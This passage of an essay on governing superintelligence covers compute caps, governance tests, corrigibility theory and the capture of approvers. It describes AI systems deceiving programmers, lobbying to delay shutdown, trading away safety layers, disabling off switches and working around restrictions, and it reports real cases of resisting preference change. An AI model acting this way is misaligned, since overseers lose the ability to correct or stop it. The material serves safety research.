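Aguirre proposes four measures. Companies would have to measure and report the computing power they use. Governments would set hard caps on the computing power used to train and run an AI, so that no system became too capable or too fast. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it did, even without negligence. Nobody could develop the most dangerous systems without first guaranteeing that they would be safe and controllable. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, he thinks governments could enforce the caps through them, using hardware locks similar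 to the security features in phones.

Solving alignment would not remove his objection. An obedient AGI could still let a few companies absorb most of the economy or make terrible weapons easy to design. A rival power might also attack to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive advantage.

When Aguirre wrote this in March 2025, AI systems still lagged in autonomy. They have since become much more autonomous. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If governments closed the gates now, they would be restricting systems that already have some of that autonomy.

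### A slow chief executive

Aguirre's later report, *Control Inversion* (2025), argues that people could not control a superintelligence, but it recommends no policy. Control here means being able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

One argument for refusing is that controlling a superintelligence that may resist means competing with something faster, more strategic and more capable than its controllers. Aguirre calls this a losing proposition "regardless of initial constraints", which goes too far. No human can beat the best chess programs on equal terms, but a program that starts with only its king cannot win. Aguirre would have to show that the constraints people could actually impose on a superintelligence are too weak.

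His argument from speed and complexity is more troubling because it doesn't depend on hostility. The analogy is to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff have 400 hours, or ten forty-hour weeks. If she takes a week to think about a decision, they wait almost a year. They are loyal and want the company to do well, so they learn to settle things without her. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the analogy "quite persuasive" in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025).

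A well-meaning guardian waiting for seven signatures to narrow the virus ban would be in the same position as the staff. Children would be dying, and the guardian might reasonably decide that the ban had never covered harmless viruses.

But people do not have to approve every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures. The slow executive could forbid any payment above a million dollars and leave smaller ones to her staff. She would still need enough information to notice a problem, time to respond and a workable way to stop it. An organisation can keep the authority to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

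Aguirre also argues that competition between developers, economic pressure to delegate to AI, and systems that may spread by themselves all weaken whatever controls exist. He allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers formally verified their systems and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually, but says this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

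He also distinguishes being safe from being in control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of parents, who are aligned with their children. A child with good parents is fairly safe but cannot overrule them.

### Six tests for a superhuman authority

Whether adults should accept a parent of this kind is a question for political theory. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without that assumption, he imagines a superintelligence with a narrow job, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and must reauthorise it periodically. The AI at least tries to do its job. Rost puts this arrangement through six tests:

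- legitimacy: whether citizens have good grounds to accept its authority, and not merely its expertise;
- accountability: whether anyone can see what it does, make it explain itself and punish it;
- corrigibility: whether identifiable human institutions can correct it or shut it down without needing abilities greater than their own;
- non-domination: whether people can effectively contest its decisions, however kind it is;
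- subsidiarity: whether it acts only where lower levels of government cannot;
- resilience: whether everything else keeps working if it fails.

Rost finds failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience that he calls structural because they come from the gap in ability itself. He thinks better institutions might repair the failures in subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity is difficult because a body that does everything better can always argue for a wider remit, and checks on such expansion are weak even among human institutions. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed European law on collective action went beyond the European Union's proper role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments didn't support it.

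The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are deeper, and Rost thinks they call for new political theory. Better tools might let people see an AI's reasoning, but if no human could follow it, citizens could neither judge that reasoning nor tell when the AI was abusing its power. Accountability and corrigibility are also at risk, but whether they fail depends more on technical problems that somebody may solve.

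Rost also argues that checks which used to be independent would start to fail together. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature, which can replace its leaders. One check makes up for the weakness of another. But the legislature can use any of them only if it can judge how well the bank is doing, perhaps with the help of its own economists. Nobody would have that ability with a superintelligence, so all the checks would weaken at once. Suppose each of three checks misses a bad decision one time in ten. If they are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same confused committee, they may all miss it one time in ten. (The numbers are invented.)

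### How much follows from the concepts

Part of Rost's conclusion, that ordinary checks fail when the gap in ability is "radical", is true by definition, because he calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough to keep those checks working. It doesn't follow that every superintelligence would create such a gap in every job, since people can often check an answer they could never have found. If an AI helped verify a treaty by telling inspectors where weapons were hidden, they could check by digging there, but it would be much harder to check a claim that there were no hidden weapons.

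The argument from non-domination depends less on such facts. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who lack effective means to contest its decisions. Anyone who accepts this definition has a reason not to empower such a ruler, even if it would cure every sick child. But this is a claim about freedom, not an estimate of how likely the ruler is to do harm. A parent in the virus case might decide that a cure was worth some domination.

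Rost's analysis also covers only one AI, and he says that several superintelligences checking one another might improve resilience and non-domination in particular. Conceptual analysis can therefore show that familiar safeguards depend on human judgement, but people can learn only from the systems themselves whether that judgement would fail, and in which jobs.

A rival proposal would limit what an AI controls and the knowledge it starts with, and put less emphasis on limiting its intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that compulsory approvals slow a superintelligence proportionally more than anyone else. Suppose a human team needs 90 days to work out how to take over a power grid, and a superintelligence needs one. If each must also spend ten days getting authorisations, the totals become 100 days and 11,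 and the superintelligence's advantage shrinks from ninety-fold to about nine-fold. The paper adds that even an AI that manipulates people into granting it control must still pass these institutional and technical barriers. The barriers give defenders more time, but people staff many of them, and an AI that has persuaded those people may only have to wait out the delay.

### The November dispute

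In late November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. According to unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report of 25 November, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Mills also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

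Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to keep "agency over the future", though neither man named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thinks people might need to limit how autonomously AI builds more powerful AI. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him on that point, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender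 human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). The Straits Times observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Amodei and Mills's sources could both be right, since he was describing his own opinion and they were describing his employees' opinions. Amodei and Altman hardly differ on the main question, as both called a handover of this kind a "terrible idea".

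The argument continued into December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements, but thought that no AI company had a workable plan for keeping people in charge. He considered every alternative to a handover at least as doomed as the handover itself, except not building superintelligence. The next day, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit.

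Amodei distinguishes tasks, such as designing a gene therapy, from governance, such as deciding whether the virus ban should permit it. But if the keyholders sign whatever the AI recommends because they can't follow the science, they have in practice handed governance to the AI without anybody voting for it.

Some people in the industry seem to expect AI to sideline humans without wanting it to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer rule by AI, but could see no other option once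 superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it.

### Who enforces the ban

Supporters of a ban reject that fatalism, along with Goertzel's premise that nobody can halt technology. But a ban needs an enforcer that can stop every company and army in every country for as long as the ban lasts. Such an enforcer would have much of the power of a singleton, and it would make mistakes.

Suppose the ban caps computing at a level that also rules out a safe system for designing gene therapies. Doctors ask for an exemption, and so does a company that wants to build a superintelligence but presents its project as medical research. The cap can also become too loose. If better software halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a machine at the limit would do the work of about a thousand such machines today. Somebody must therefore be able to both tighten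 and loosen the cap, and whoever gains control of that person can lift the ban.

Most supporters want it to be possible to lift the refusal later. Aguirre says that humanity may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely. By Rost's count, more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement against uncontrolled development, which calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe. Those conditions are a correction channel that depends on the opinions of scientists and the public, and a company with persuasive AI could try to influence both groups.

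The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. The assembly could correct a bad limit, but lobbyists would try to influence its members as soon as their identities were known. Alternatively, states could avoid a central enforcer by monitoring one another and threatening any rival that came close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that countries facing such a prospect might consider preventive action, including war.

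A ban therefore brings back part of the dilemma, but in an easier form. Its enforcer has to outwit human developers, who need money, electricity, staff and chips from a few known factories. Its inspectors can be as clever as the people they inspect. When the enforcer makes a mistake, humans petition it, and other humans can investigate those petitions at human speed. The dominant institution described by Finnveden and his co-authors had the same advantage. A temporary ban can also do some good. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario that Buterin answered, want to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, so that society has more time to solve the problems.

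The advantage shrinks as the permitted tools improve. A developer could use legal AI systems to hide a data centre, draft a petition for an exemption and find the official most likely to grant it. Someone could also combine several permitted tools into one system with the autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to keep apart. Inspectors would have good tools too, and would need them, because after a single successful evasion their institution, designed to deal with humans, could be facing a superintelligence.

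## Whether a superintelligent guardian can be built to accept correction

If a ban on superintelligence fails, or people lift it, whoever builds the first guardian will want to be able to fix it afterwards. The guardian therefore has to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. Researchers have been trying since 2014 to describe a corrigible system precisely, which has proved hard even in theory.

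### Why an AI would protect its goal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other AIs. So a guardian that adopted every signed amendment would still not be corrigible if it hid the clinical trials that might lead anyone to sign one.

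Most goals give an AI reasons to resist correction. A guardian that mistakenly tries to keep the number of engineered viruses at zero may understand that its designers made a mistake. But if it lets them correct its goal, the world will contain more engineered viruses, and it judges that future by the goal it has now. It therefore has a reason to resist even without a fear of death or a love of power. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces supplementary material to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to being offered a pill that would make you want to murder people. You would refuse it, even though you would enjoy the murders afterwards.

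Soares and his co-authors think it is a mistake to add penalties for behavior such as deception or blocking the off switch, because the AI still gains by misleading its programmers and will search for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Making the AI uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Suppose an AI has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and must learn what satisfies them. It will investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake was the instruction to maximise satisfaction, and the AI is not uncertain about that instruction.

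### Paying an AI to be indifferent

To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues studied an AI with a single shutdown button. They wanted a scoring rule under which the AI:

- shuts down if somebody presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- has no incentive to press it or to get somebody else to press it;
- builds other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too;
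- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The simplest rule gives the AI one score for doing its job and another for shutting down after somebody presses the button, but the scores are hard to choose. Suppose the AI expects to score 100 by carrying on and 20 by shutting down, and there is an even chance that its programmers will press the button. Its expected score is 60. If it can give up 10 points to deceive them so that they never press it, it will score 90, so it deceives them. If shutting down scores 200 instead, the AI gains from a shutdown and may do something alarming to bring one about. Both scores must be 100 for the AI to gain nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown.

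Even then, the scores won't stay equal, because the AI's prospects keep changing. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, proposed a correction called utility indifference, which recalculates the balance as the AI goes along. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives a payment:

payment = (expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses)

With scores of 100 and 20, the AI receives 80 extra points in the lower-scoring case. It then expects 100 in both cases, so it won't give up even one point to influence whether the button is pressed.

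An AI that is compensated for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down won't sacrifice any reward to keep its shutdown button working. Suppose it is writing software for a fleet of cranes, and making the cranes obey a stop command would take a little extra effort. The programmers could set a severe penalty for leaving the cranes running after a shutdown, but the compensation would cancel the penalty, so the AI wouldn't make the effort.

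The compensation also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. The AI could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the AI's expected score in those cases is 10. The compensation gives it 10 in the other cases as well, so it builds the arm. An AI that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every setback, so that frightened programmers would press the button for it.

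It is also unclear what shutting down should involve. An AI halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it dropped all its loads at once, but dismantling what it had built might take days. The problem is worse for a guardian, because nobody would be enforcing the ban on plagues while it was off, and someone who wanted to release one might welcome the keyholders' decision to shut it down.

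### Holtman's car factory

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) repaired much of this. His example is an AI that runs a car factory and can build ten cars per period. A petrol car earns it 2 points and an electric car 1. Eventually people stop wanting petrol cars and press a button, after which each petrol car loses the AI 2 points. If the AI leaves them alone, they press the button after six periods. But the AI can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby them.

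In Holtman's simulations, an ordinary AI lobbied people to delay pressing its stop button whenever it had any power to do so. When one round of lobbying delayed the press by two periods, the AI eventually settled into lobbying every other period, and people never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime.

Holtman's safety layer gives the AI a compensating reward, similar to Armstrong's, when people press the button. With this reward, the AI built petrol cars for six periods and then switched to electric ones, however much lobbying power it had.

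Holtman also had the AI treat its scoring rule as part of the world, where an accident, an attacker or the AI itself could alter it. Soares and his co-authors had modelled the rule as something outside the world that nothing could damage. Holtman's change gives the AI a reason to protect the whole rule, including the part that governs what it does after someone presses the button, because a successor with a different rule would score worse under the present one. The tendency to guard goals, which caused the original problem, now helps preserve the button. A further penalty discourages the AI from neglecting the equipment it will need after the press.

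Holtman proved that, under certain conditions, even a maximally intelligent AI of this kind behaves like one with only the normal goal (plus that penalty) until somebody presses the button, and like one with only the shutdown goal afterwards. The most important condition is that the AI always has a best action that leaves its scoring rule intact. Holtman also found that he couldn't finish the proof without assuming that the rest of the world reacts the same way whichever rule the AI is running. If this condition fails, the AI can build a device that makes its prospects after a shutdown look worse in the calculation than they are, and so increase the compensation added to its score. He designed an improved version to deal with this.

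Some of the safety depends on engineering instead of proof. The AI must lose more than it gains by disabling the button, so Holtman suggests a control centre that keeps sending signed permission to continue. If the permission stops arriving, that counts as pressing the button, so the AI would have to steal or crack the signing key to disable it. He also found no guaranteed way to make the AI build an off switch into every helper. For example, a helper that makes only petrol engines never triggers the penalty for petrol cars. He expects an advanced AI to keep control of its helpers anyway, since its own plans may change. He later found that an AI can meet all the formal conditions and still lobby people for other reasons.

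### The Weasel and the Cat

All of this holds only in what Holtman calls non-hostile universes. One of the two animals he uses to illustrate a hostile universe is the Unstoppable Weasel, which gets into the AI's computer and chews the wiring, scrambling the AI's scoring rule. No design can be corrigible in a world that contains the Weasel, because by assumption nothing can keep it out.

The Bribal Cat offers the AI extra petrol cars if the AI will delete its own safety layer. In the simulation, the AI refused four cars and accepted six, and its successor then lobbied to delay the button press. Holtman made the AI harder to bribe by deducting 10,000 points for any change to its scoring rule. It then turned down 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006.

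A larger penalty would raise the price again, but it would also make the AI easier to threaten. Suppose an attacker threatens to rewrite the AI's scoring rule unless it hands over two petrol cars. The AI would lose 4 points by giving up the cars and 10,000 if the rule were rewritten, so it should hand them over if the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being real. A very large penalty could also lead the AI to devote enormous resources to protecting itself from meteorites.

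A world with a hostile superintelligence is a hostile universe, so Holtman's proof bears mainly on the danger that the guardian's own goals are wrong. It also shows that an outside rival would have to either break into the guardian or find the right inducement to sway it. Holtman says that nobody yet knows how to make a corrigible AI fail safely once an attack has succeeded. But he finds it encouraging that an AI that foresees a successful attack will try to ensure that its corrupted successor still serves the original goal as well as possible.

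### Ranking the values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate values and ranks them instead of balancing their scores. The AI should wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects and do its task, in that order of importance. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower value can make up for acting without approval. For instance, if waiting for approval earns 100 points, acting without it loses 100, and everything else can change the total by at most 150, the AI always waits.

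This works only because the value of the task has an upper limit. Even if such a guardian saw that narrowing the virus ban today would save a million children, it would still wait for the signatures, because saving any number of children could not count for more than that limit.

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy for such an AI is always to wait, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. This holds even when people and the AI can each see things the other can't, and when people make mistakes. If the AI has learned the five values imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

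Long tasks are harder, because an AI might break a rule now to gain more reward later. Nayebi gives a bound for this case too, and his AI passes the five values on to every AI it creates. But the proof requires that a violation now lower the AI's total reward by more than the AI could gain in all later rounds. Let *w* be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and let *g* be how much the AI values the next round compared with this one. Violating that value lowers the total by less than *w*. The three more important values all have larger weights, so later rounds can change the total by more than 8*wg*/(1 − *g*). The condition can hold only if *g* is below 1/9, and the bound on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra round. An AI that cares this little about the future is a poor model of a guardian that has to prevent a plague next year.

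Nayebi also asks what people could find out about an AI after an attacker has altered it. He proves that no method can decide, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, someone could build an AI that does something catastrophic if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A method that could always determine whether such an AI will misbehave could also determine whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that.

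This is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns arbitrary AIs. Engineers can prove things about a system they have designed to be easy to check. But they don't control what an attacker leaves behind, so it may be wiser to replace a hacked guardian with a clean copy than to inspect it.

Inspectors can also ask a narrower question: whether an AI will violate corrigibility within a limited number of steps. Nayebi shows that this check is feasible. Inspectors can do it without seeing the AI's weights or its users' data, by using a "zero-knowledge" proof, from which they learn only whether the system passed. He thinks the method could cover the lengths that developers use in today's safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). However, a guardian might act for centuries, and an attacker who knew the limit could program it to misbehave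 just after that point. People would have to repeat the check for as long as the guardian ran, and keep the power to stop it between checks.

### The off-switch game

Holtman's AI accepts correction because it is compensated for doing so, and Nayebi's because deference outranks its other values. Neither AI learns from the correction that its plan was bad. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design in which the AI has its own reason to want supervision. Their robot tries to do what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

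Suppose that a guardian is considering whether to narrow the virus ban. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the change would only help doctors, which is worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that it would also help someone make a plague, which is worth −20. Its options are then worth:

- acting alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
- stopping: 0;
- deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

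Deferring is best because the overseer allows the good change and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human never makes a mistake, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision to press the off switch gives the robot evidence that the action was bad, which a power cut caused by lightning would not.

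Now suppose the overseer gets the answer backwards with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which is better than stopping only if *e* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If the overseer is wrong more often than that, the guardian should drop the idea without asking.

The guardian's tolerance for human error also depends on how sure it is of itself:

| Guardian's confidence that the change is good | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
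|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never, if she ever errs |

A guardian that is 95 per cent confident in its own judgement will bypass an overseer who is wrong one time in ten. Sometimes that is the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell et al. give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might consider every human as unreliable as a toddler.

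As a guardian learns more about people, it has less to learn from their decisions. Beyond Yudkowsky's "Bayesian Boundary", where it can already predict whatever they would say, it would learn nothing new if they pressed its off switch, so it would lose its incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that if a robot can learn about a person's preferences in some other way, it may disable its off switch, do so, and then decide for itself.

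*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an overseer with limited rationality. In that model, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the overseer wants, so its designers must not use learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

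### Obeying the wrong people

In the game, *e* is the overseer's rate of honest mistakes, but an enemy could raise it deliberately. If a hostile superintelligence controls her completely, *e* is 1 and deferring is worth −8, because she blocks every good change and approves every bad one. An enemy with less influence could try to discredit her. Raising her error rate from 5 to 15 per cent would make the guardian with 95 per cent confidence stop asking, and people could then no longer correct it.

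Nayebi's guardian would keep asking the overseer and waiting for her answer even if she decided by tossing a coin, which makes deferring worth −1 in the first example. This protects honest but fallible overseers from an overconfident guardian, but it would protect corrupt ones equally well. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, since an AI can be perfectly corrigible and do harm, or do good while ignoring its off switch. To show that his own design helps people on balance, he has to assume a vigilant overseer, who switches the AI off whenever her evidence suggests that stopping would be better.

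A corrigible guardian is only as safe as the people it obeys. The more corrigible it is, the more faithfully it will carry out an amendment that exempts the keyholders' own laboratories from the virus ban. Holtman raises a milder version of the problem, in which an AI's owners control the stop button but profit from the behaviour everybody else wants to stop. Corrigibility addresses the threat from the guardian itself, but it makes the keyholders more valuable targets for every other enemy, so they need protection too.

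### Whether a near miss corrects itself

All of these designs try to state corrigibility exactly, but Christiano, who made the strategy-stealing argument, thinks that getting it roughly right may be enough. An AI doesn't need to understand all human values to predict that people want it to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. If it cares about such wishes, he argues, it will want to fix its own faults too. When such an AI builds a successor, it will try to make the successor want what the overseer wants, even though its own aims are still slightly off. Each generation would then be better than the last, just as a ball released anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's argument in order to criticise it. It describes the basin as an abstract picture of engineers testing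 a design, understanding what is wrong and fixing it.

A great deal depends on whether errors shrink or grow from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose the first AI misjudges its overseers' wishes 10 per cent of the time. If each generation halves the error rate, the tenth successor will be wrong about 0.01 per cent of the time. If each generation instead raises the rate by a tenth, the tenth successor will be wrong about 26 per cent of the time, and it will be far more capable than the AI that people tested.

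Yudkowsky expects something more like the second case. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because it conflicts with the abilities that make an AI useful. Developers train AIs to find clever ways around obstacles, and a programmer's restriction is an obstacle. Training may also produce what the post calls "brittle proxies" for corrigibility, which look right in training and go wrong later. For instance, a guardian might learn to keep its keyholders satisfied, which would look like corrigibility until the guardian became clever enough to satisfy them with a false report.

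Yudkowsky and Soares also cite their experience in workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, which produced no good solution to the shutdown problem. Whenever somebody fixed one incentive, another appeared. They take this as a sign that there is no simple, natural form of an AI that lets people keep correcting it. But they admit that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

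The workshops are good evidence that nobody has a formula for corrigibility, but weaker evidence about what training can produce, since programmers have trained AIs to do many things without a formula. The gap in Christiano's argument is that learning corrigibility can fail, as he grants, and the failures that matter most would come in situations unlike anything in training. The basin of attraction he describes also leads towards whatever the overseer prefers, so a dictator's guardian would become better and better at serving the dictator.

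In a podcast interview with Wilbin, the researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Most designs treat corrigibility as a limit on some other goal, such as making the world good, and that other goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. Harms argues that removing the other goal would remove those reasons. He says essentially nobody has tested this, and there are no benchmarks or training runs so far. If it worked, it would produce the most obedient guardian, with no values of its own that might lead it to oppose a bad order.

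### What current models show

Some developers have written rules about accepting correction. According to THE Journal, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The draft would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's constitution explains how its model Claude should act and why. Axios reported in November 2026 that the company says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

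Microsoft's ranking resembles Nayebi's, but writing a ranking down doesn't build it into a model. Nayebi objects that the usual training methods, including one that Anthropic developed, blend every rule into a single learned score. Nothing then guarantees that the model will defer when deferring conflicts with finishing the task.

Experiments can partly settle whether models learn the reasons behind such rules or only the behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories in which AIs behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits. The advice training supports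 Christiano's view, since the models carried a lesson over to a very different situation, while the direct training's failure to improve the audit results looks more like Yudkowsky's brittle proxies.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because some methods can generalise well even if most do not. But a guardian would constantly meet situations that nobody had trained it for.

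Models also still fail to respect limits in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, and say that they and others had predicted such behaviour since the 2000s. A model may fail in these ways simply because it treats finishing the job as what it is supposed to do, so the failures don't prove that it has a lasting goal to protect.

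Good behaviour is even harder to interpret. Current models can't take over the world, so nobody has seen how one would respond to correction if it could safely refuse. A model that would resist only if it had at least an even chance of winning would look exactly like a corrigible one in every test where its chance was lower. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity, but the model may notice that it is fake. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be playing the part of a corrigible AI, for reasons that would no longer hold if it became much more intelligent. Experiments on today's models can show which training methods carry over to new situations, but not whether the best of them would carry over to a model that could safely refuse correction.

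Developers therefore also build controls that don't depend on the AI's consent. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a sensible precaution with current models. But an AI that thought fifty times as fast as people, like the staff in Aguirre's analogy, could do almost half an hour of human thinking in 35 seconds. And the order could stop only jobs that OpenAI controls, so an AI that had already copied itself to someone else's computers would keep running.

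## Whether the people who approve changes can be kept from capture

A corrigible guardian carries out whatever its keyholders properly approve, so an enemy who cannot deceive the guardian will target the keyholders instead. On 21 February 2025, thieves did something similar to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept a large reserve in a wallet that paid out only when at least three people approved a transfer. The thieves altered what those people saw when they reviewed a transfer, and Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

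The signers were authorized, and they meant to approve what their screens showed, a routine transfer to the intended address. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the malicious code targeted only Bybit's wallets, though others used the same software. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers also approved the transfer without checking its full details on a separate hardware device. Requiring three signatures didn't help because the same false display deceived all the signers.

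### What a signature leaves out

Unless it is forged, a digital signature shows that somebody used a particular key to approve a particular text. It doesn't show whether the signer understood the text, believed a lie about it, or signed because somebody was threatening her daughter. The guardian could ask her, but if she is frightened or deceived, she will probably give the same answer as an honest and well-informed keyholder.

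Goertzel's AI Nanny had a similar weakness, because people's objections to its plans would depend on how it presented them. The commenter jimrandomh made this point in 2011 under Althaus's post and added that an action might be too complicated for anyone to object to, that an AI could split an outrageous plan into innocent-looking pieces, and that most people might come to trust the AI so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

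Even conscientious keyholders would find it hard to resist a plan split into innocent-looking amendments. Suppose that in March they let hospitals make harmless viruses for gene therapy. In June they excuse small laboratories from inspection, because the inspectors are overworked and children are waiting for treatment. In September they let laboratories post genetic material abroad without a licence. Each amendment has an honest argument behind it, but together they let a small laboratory make a plague and mail it abroad. To catch this, the keyholders would have to judge each amendment together with all the earlier ones and guess what later ones might add.

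It would help if keyholders could accept persuasion and refuse manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Keyholders should be open to persuasion by the doctors but protected from manipulation by the man who wants a plague. But they may not be able to tell the two apart, because they can inspect the reasons in a brilliant but misleading report and still find them excellent.

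### One conversation and eight weeks

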